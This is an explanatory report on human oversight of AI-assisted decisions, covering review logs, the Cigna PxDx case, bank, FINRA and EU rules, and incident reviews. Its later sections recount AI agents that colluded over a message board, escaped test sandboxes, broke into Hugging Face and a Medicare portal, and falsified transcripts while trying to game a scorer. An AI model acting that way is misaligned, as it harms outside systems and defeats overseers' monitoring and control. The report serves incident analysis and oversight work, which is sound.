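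### Override rates and review times

Compliance teams often look at how frequently people override the AI system and how long they spend on each case. These figures are easy to collect because the software logs them for every decision, but they are also easy to misread.

Two handlers each receive 1,000 recommendations to refuse a claim, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Handler A | Handler B |
|---|---|---|
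| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 18 |

Handler A's review is perfect and handler B's is nearly worthless, but an activity log would supply only the first row. To fill in the other rows, someone has to reread the files and decide which recommendations were wrong. An override rate of zero may mean that the assistant made no mistakes or that the handlers have stopped looking for them. If the rate falls after an update, the assistant may have improved, or it may now write more persuasive summaries.

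Rereading a random sample wouldn't quickly show how good a handler is either. Of 300 recommendations, only about six would be wrong, which is too few to tell a good handler from a mediocre one. The team could instead plant test claims with known mistakes. Airports do something similar, using software to add images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, such as a missing page, unlike the squirrels in Draft One's police reports. The insurer would also have to make sure that no test claim led to a payment or a letter. Handlers who learned to spot the test claims would look better than they are.

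Review times are hard to interpret because the log records only when somebody opened and confirmed a recommendation. The handler of the dishwasher claim took 58 seconds, but could have read the report in another window beforehand. An interval of 20 minutes may include a careful reading or a phone call, so no length of time can prove that a proper review took place. A short interval is more informative. Nobody can read a two-page report in two seconds, so a time like that rules out a proper review if the logs cover every place where the handler could have read the file.

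Comparing review times with file length gives a better indication. If handlers take as long over a two-page file as over a 30-page one, they are probably not reading the longer one. The team can also check whether handlers had enough hours for the reviews. Reviewing 4,000 refusals for five minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person. If the staff rota allowed 50 hours for the task, the team would know without opening any files that the reviews hadn't happened as described.

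### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, reported on internal documents about a system called PxDx. The system checked tests and procedures against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign off refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

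At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for about 74 doctors.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx matched codes without using AI and sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody went without care because of the review, which took place after treatment. If a doctor only had to confirm that a code wasn't on a list, an average of 1.2 seconds might have been enough. But then the control was a code check, and it would be wrong to describe it to patients or regulators as a doctor's judgement of medical necessity. The average also can't show whether doctors opened a few difficult files and approved the rest in bulk.

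Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, accusing it of letting an algorithm replace the individual medical review it owed them. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the doctors' reviews had been adequate.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's caution that a high volume of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene, may undermine human oversight. A reviewer also needs the expertise and information to judge an action and the authority to stop it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that an approval process that requires little more than clicking a button won't necessarily provide meaningful oversight.

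### US bank guidance and its gap

The invented insurer doesn't have to follow American banking guidance, but banks have tested models systematically for longer than most businesses. From 2011 they worked under SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on managing model risk. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2.

Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before using it by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The bank then keeps monitoring the model as products, customers and markets change. If a model predicts loan defaults, for example, the bank can check after a year how many of the borrowers the model rated as safe have stopped paying. Refusals are harder to check because the bank can't see whether the applicants would have repaid. These principles also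 apply to vendor models, even if the vendor won't disclose the code.

The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own governance. The guidance's definition of a model also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. SR 26-2 therefore covers a bank's model for predicting defaults, but not the language model that drafts a letter to a rejected applicant or the agent that sends it. The OCC announced in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026),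 that the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The American Banker piece supports removing a framework that doesn't suit language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing it. It predicted that examiners would keep asking banks how they test and challenge such systems, and they have. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quoted an unnamed source as saying that AI came up in every bank examination. By October, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the three agencies were asking whether banks could clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

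Two later documents fill part of the gap. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework that gives state examiners questions to ask, documents to request and an optional worksheet for rating the risk of each use of AI. Alabama plans to use the framework in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

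The OCC's framework of 4 November, Bulletin 2026-54, deals mainly with the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Under assurance, one of its six headings, examiners look for evidence that controls still work, including tests, independent challenge and audit. Greenberg Traurig adds that consequential, autonomous or rapidly changing systems may need more frequent audits. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (National Law Review, 2026) lists keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions as a practical consideration. Without those records, a bank couldn't apply a pass rule to what an agent did.

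The OCC rates a system's risk by what it can do and how much harm could follow, and gives little weight to how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Cigna's code-matching tool supports this view, since it led to hundreds of thousands of refusals even though the company described it as too simple to count as AI.

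Still, the OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and added no new requirements. It doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the 16 components, and it doesn't assign a fixed set of controls to each level of risk. A bank must choose its own pass rules and sample sizes and be ready to defend them. Mayer Brown describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, so banks that answer to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC have no federal equivalent.

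### FINRA's expectations of brokers

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires each member firm under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. The rule applies whatever technology the firm uses. In October 2026, FINRA's chief information officer, quoted in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

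FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, describes how firms might meet that obligation. They may store logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its staff, its procedures may also need to address how reliable that AI is. For example, if a compliance department uses a language model to screen brokers' emails, somebody must test the model as another control.

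FINRA's members most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. The logged prompt and output of such a tool can look faultless even if the model received only part of a document, as the insurer's assistant did. The tester therefore also needs the original document, which the firm may store in a different system.

FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their user's authority, and that outcomes can be hard to trace through many steps. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, where to put a human check and how to restrict what the agent can do. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a further FINRA discussion from January, which raised the same difficulty of tracing outcomes for testing and for reviews after an incident. All of this is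 advice, but a firm that let an agent contact customers and couldn't reconstruct what it had told them would find it hard to argue that its supervision was reasonably designed.

Examiners at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, will prioritize how firms monitor the AI they use in areas such as fraud detection, back-office work and trading in fiscal year 2027, according to National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* (2026).

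### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes logging a legal duty, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An assistant that handles home insurance claims isn't on the list. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name to it, from the deployer, which uses it:

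| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act doesn't prescribe individual fields for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A lender could probably satisfy Article 12 with something like the insurer's activity log, which doesn't record the reasons for the decision or what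 the handler saw.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and insurers can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules already require insurers to have separate risk management, compliance and internal audit functions, so in practice these second- and third-line functions would do much of the monitoring.

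These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Six months is a short time to keep logs for assurance work. Suppose a health insurer deletes its April logs in October, then discovers in November that its pricing system has been skipping the second page of medical reports since the spring. It could correct new quotes but might no longer be able to identify the customers it overcharged in April. Six months is a minimum, and other laws may require firms to keep logs longer, but data protection law discourages them from keeping personal information they no longer need. The insurer could reasonably delete the full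 prompts early and keep the version number and page counts, which reveal little about anyone's health and would be enough to find the affected customers.

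## How do service owners and AI developers learn from failures?

Compliance staff can show that the insurer's assistant sometimes receives only part of a report, but only the service owner and the AI developers can repair the import service. Their review starts from the same logs and is useful only if it changes how the service works.

### From a log to a change

A review of a failure has five steps: noticing the failure, reconstructing the sequence of events, finding what contributed to the failure, assigning people changes to make, and later checking that the failure hasn't recurred.

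The log of the refused claim had contained a sign of a problem since 10:29:47, but nobody compared the one page sent to the assistant with the two pages the claimant had uploaded.

The reviewer rebuilds the sequence by combining the entries from every system into one timeline. Ordinary faults can put entries in the wrong order. For example, if the claims system's clock ran two minutes slow, the handler would appear to have opened the recommendation before the assistant made it.

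The reviewer then asks what would have had to be different for the insurer to pay the claim. There are several answers, and each leads to a different change:

| What contributed | Change | Who can make it | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import service dropped page two | Repair the import service | AI developers | Compare pages uploaded with pages received on every claim |
| The assistant recommended a refusal on an incomplete file | Block recommendations when the page counts differ | AI developers | Submit test claims with a page missing |
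| The handler spent one minute on the claim | Allow more time for each refusal | Service owner | Compare staff hours with the number of refusals |
| Nobody was looking for missing pages | Send an alert when the page counts differ | Service owner | Trigger the alert and see who responds |

The insurer can count pages on every claim, so it would know within days whether the repair had worked. Repairs for rare failures are harder to check. Suppose an organisation has averaged one serious failure every two months, at random times, and then makes a change that does nothing. It still has a 37% chance (e^−1) of going two months without a serious failure and a 5% chance (e^−3) of going six. It would therefore need about six months without one before it had decent evidence that the change had worked, and by then it might have replaced the AI model.

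### Correcting the error or changing the rule

Repairing the import service does not change the insurer's aims. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris called this kind of correction single-loop learning. In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), he compared it to a thermostat that switches on the heating whenever a room falls below a set temperature. In double-loop learning, people also question the aims themselves, such as the set temperature.

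For the insurer, that would mean asking whether it should judge the claims department on speed, or whether an assistant should recommend refusals at all. The first question matters because managers who give handlers more time but keep the speed target will probably take that time back in the next busy month.

A dropped page needs a repair, but an insurer that reconsidered its aims after every such fault would settle few claims. Argyris complained that organisations avoid questioning their aims even when they need to, because the answer may embarrass someone. He described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five employees knew the product was failing six years before top management dropped it, but middle managers softened their warnings. This is a single case that Argyris chose to illustrate his own theory, so it doesn't show how often managers soften warnings.

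### What debriefs achieve

Many organisations examine failures in a debrief, also called an after-action review. The people involved compare what they intended with what happened, and agree what to do differently. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that debriefs help a good deal.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average effect of debriefs on performance of d = 0.67. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found d = 0.79. The d value is the difference between the average results with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.67 means the average debriefed person or team did better than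 about 75% of those without a debrief, and a d of 0.79 means about 79%.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects for individuals and teams, and in simulations and real settings. But the two analyses presumably share many studies, so the later one is only partly independent confirmation. Both analyses also concern how well people performed a task after a debrief, often in training, which is quite different from whether a large organisation stops repeating a failure.

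Like audit and feedback, a debrief works by changing what people do. Handlers might learn from it to count pages, but it can't repair the import service. It has no effect on the assistant unless somebody changes the assistant's instructions, data or software.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, some customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's shopping site and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users logged a problem on the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed a software deployment. *Governing AI Agents*, an article from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, reports several serious outages in one week, including one that lasted six hours.

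On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology staff met to review the outages. The Financial Times had obtained internal emails and a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

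Amazon disputed much of this. It told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder reports the sign-off rule as fact, and Wharton states that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews, but neither mentions the company's denial.

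The accounts of the cause conflict less than they seem to. Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A bad change made on an agent's advice is AI-assisted, even if the AI wrote none of the code. The accounts of how many such incidents occurred are harder to reconcile. The note may have been about a trend in outages generally, with AI as one factor among several, but only Amazon has the incident records that could settle this.

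Even the single incident that Amazon acknowledged supports several remedies, depending on which cause the reviewers choose:

| Chosen cause | Remedy that follows | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes received too little checking | A senior engineer signs off on each one | The senior engineer trusts the same wiki |
| The wiki was out of date | Every page gets an owner and an expiry date | The agent draws bad advice from another source |
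| The engineer didn't check the advice | The agent must show its source and the source's date | An engineer in a hurry doesn't look |
| One change could stop checkout for a huge number of customers | Changes go to a few customers first, and software reverses them if errors rise | Some faults appear only slowly |

Requiring senior engineers to sign off on changes is the most visible remedy, but it adds to their work. At the software company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers who received more changes mostly responded by approving more of them without comment. A gradual release would have limited the damage whether the engineer, the agent or the wiki was at fault, so Amazon could adopt gradual releases without first settling whether AI was to blame.

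Wharton's article repeats the wiki story but mostly blames language models, which it says predict text without understanding it. That diagnosis would justify restricting agents across the company, but it seems too broad for this incident because an outdated page could also have misled a new employee.

None of these remedies addresses how fast Amazon wants its engineers to change the software that takes customers' payments. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, came closer to addressing this when he told Fortune that he opposed "speed for its own sake", not using AI.

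### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents must exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some exchanged messages on an improvised board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

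OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed after the agents' activity had overloaded an internal software service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

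Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That is fair for May and June, but OpenAI did act on 5 July, when its staff treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, they cleared the first message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although the responders on 27 June had already come across it.

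This resembles Argyris's example of a failing product, where people lower down had the information that top management needed. But at OpenAI, there may have been no warning for anyone to soften, because agents probing a network during a hacking test may have looked like a sign that the test was working as planned.

### Who read the records, and in what order

After an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, Hugging Face first examined its records by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI models had refused the job because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers.

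By then, Hugging Face knew how the intruder had entered and which credentials it had touched. It also knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not whose system it was. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. The intruder had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

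On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which recounts OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Neither company had identified the intruder from its own records, but they did so in a day once they shared their findings.

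OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later it corrected this, explaining that the model was a research prototype never meant for release (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of that model. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

| Reader | When | Main records | What the reader established |
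|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 16 July | More than 17,000 logged events | What the intruder had reached |
| OpenAI's security staff | 19–20 July | Security alerts and files stored by the agents | That the agents were OpenAI's |
| Outside investigators | Six days on site, under terms agreed on 29 July | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | How the agents cooperated and what they were trying to do |
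| OpenAI, with outside advisers | Until 26 August | Security records and training runs since May | Which warnings it had missed and how the behaviour grew in training |

### What the outside investigators could see

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

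The investigators' understanding depended on which records OpenAI gave them. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, selected by whether an agent had interacted with the message board. The first search was likely to miss agents that read the board and declined to join in. The investigators write that each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

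The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, though many transcripts were missing small parts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications.

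The three investigators could not have got through all the transcripts in six days by themselves, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI readers made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the conduct of the agents in the transcripts look better, or their coordination more impressive, than it was.

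OpenAI set the investigation's scope and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June but write that nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes, and they could not run the main model involved. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they had to be able to tell readers if it removed anything important.

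This review was unusually open for an AI company, but it covered only the agents. It did not examine whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the run on 27 June, and the public has only the company's own account of that decision. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has since also asked for outside experts to lead or check investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

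### The cause of the break-in and OpenAI's changes

On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had an impossible task and could already produce the expected answer by cheating, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject it.

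OpenAI's analysis supports the view that impossible tasks drove the agents' behaviour. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If impossible tasks were the cause, OpenAI should remove them or give agents an acceptable way to stop. If the agents were instead drawn to the solutions themselves, it should keep those out of reach. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

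Missed warnings were a separate cause. To address them, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success at tasks. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also writing clearer rules on which concerns to escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

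The 30-minute rule is the closest of these changes to double-loop learning. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff pause the run after a severe alert unless somebody can show that it's a false alarm. But the rule's effect depends heavily on which alerts count as severe, and a responder who thinks that odd network activity is normal in a hacking test might still classify it as minor.

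OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned about this incident, so they may do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI also already had an alert on 27 June, which people read and investigated.

Some of the changes were also unfinished when OpenAI published them. Under "Changes made", its technical report lists tools for halting evaluations across the company and a framework for escalating alerts, but describes both as still in development. Other measures had already delayed OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

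### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI also searched its older records. A review spanning billions of training and evaluation runs uncovered an incident from June, in which an agent with a research task about medical spending had gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

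| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

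The defence minister said that the portal held aggregate figures on health care use and no individual medical histories. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Even so, the agency responsible for the portal did not know about the intrusion for 84 days. OpenAI knew for at least 30 of those days. During that period, the company published its reports on Hugging Face, including a plan to clarify who decides about notifying affected parties.

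Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The investigation could also examine how staff monitor the inbox OpenAI wrote to, which receives security tips from the public. Staff checked it in a "daily sweep", yet almost 36 hours passed before they found the message. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

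The remedy again depends on the cause. If OpenAI's security staff needed a month to understand what the agent had done, better tools for reading transcripts would help. If they understood it by 12 August and then waited for someone to approve the email, the company needs a deadline for notifying victims. Services Australia could shorten its part of the delay by giving AI companies a contact who answers at any hour.

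### Anthropic's changes in August

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records. The review began on 23 July, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office that draws on Anthropic's answers. A week later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

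The tests took place in an outside evaluator's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

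Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Before restarting them, it introduced several changes:

- Software now watches tests as they run. If a model tries to leave the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers must commit to checking before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to monitoring the model while it works.
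- They must also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.
- Prompts must state limits as instructions. "You do not have internet access" had been false in the July cases, and a model that finds the statement to be false may draw the wrong conclusion about what is real. "You should not access the internet" remains valid even if somebody misconfigures the environment.

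Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It suspected that flawed training tasks, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks and then gave it simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of the simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

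Few incident reviews can test a suspected cause with an experiment like this one. An insurer, for example, can't repeat April's claims with a different handler. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, which is a good reason to remove them. But it doesn't measure how much they contributed to the real incidents, and Anthropic says they were not the only cause.

In an earlier effort to remove flawed training tasks, Anthropic froze changes to its tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. But in some cases, human reviewers dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, much as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule.

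### What would show that a developer has learned?

The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of learning. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which AI agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users didn't want. Better monitoring may raise that number even if the agents' behaviour stays the same or improves. The Medicare incident became public in September but happened in June, so it isn't evidence that the changes OpenAI announced in August failed.

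Response times are easier to compare than the number of incidents. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the break-ins at Hugging Face nine days after the first one, and took up to 54 days to document the Medicare incident. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. If developers published the dates when each incident began, when it was detected and stopped, and when the victim learned of it, outsiders could see whether these intervals were getting shorter.

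Developers can't confirm that a problem is fixed by waiting for months without a failure, because they release new models faster than rare failures recur. They can create test cases instead. Anthropic reports that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release checks, and that it has since added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. A model passes if it stops and reports the problem.

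The same approach could work for staff. OpenAI could stage an ambiguous alert during a real hacking test, without telling the people on call, and see whether they pause the run within 30 minutes. The alert would have to differ from the one on 27 June, because everyone at the company has presumably read about that one.

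## What can the people affected see and challenge?

Even if the insurer repairs its import service and retrains its handlers, the claimant with the ruined kitchen floor will still be £4,800 short. The claimant has a refusal letter and their own copy of the plumber's report, but the insurer and its suppliers hold most of the other records that could overturn the decision.

| Step | Record the claimant needs | Who holds it |
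|---|---|---|
| Learn that AI was involved | A notice that an AI assistant recommended the refusal | Insurer |
| Ask for information | A reference number that leads to the decision record | Insurer, which should print it on the letter |
| Receive an explanation | The clause, the reason for applying it, and the list of files the assistant received | Insurer; the AI supplier may hold the model version and instructions |
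| Correct a fact | Both pages of the plumber's report, and proof of the upload | Claimant and insurer |
| Get a person to reconsider | The complete claim file and the first handler's reasons | Insurer |
| Complain or sue | The original decision record and all later correspondence | Insurer and claimant |

A claimant who believes that a person read both pages has no reason to ask which files a machine received, so the later steps depend heavily on the notice. The claimant's right to that notice under data protection law depends largely on what the handler did in that one minute.

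### Does a one-minute sign-off count as a human decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decision-making without being asked, and Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

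Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22. British organisations can now automate most of their significant decisions if they provide four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

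The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability or finances. That requirement is little help when the decision is about a leaking dishwasher. Ministers can make regulations about which cases count, and the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

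EU case law gives less weight to a quick confirmation. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. By analogy, an insurer would still fall under Article 22 if a handler confirmed almost every recommendation unread. British courts don't have to follow recent EU rulings, but they may take them into account.

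### What the Uber drivers' judges wanted to see

A case from Amsterdam illustrates the difference between a nominal and a real human decision. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. It said that software detected suspicious patterns and that two employees on its risk team then made the final decision, under internal rules that required them to consider other facts too. In 2021 a court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

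On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, so the court found real human intervention plausible enough in that case.

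The two courts considered the same procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence of what the employees had contributed. A name and a time of 10:32 would be weak evidence of that. The insurer's fuller decision record would be worse for its case, because it shows the handler opened neither page of the report. The insurer could defend the refusal as a human decision only if a person had examined the claim and the record showed it.

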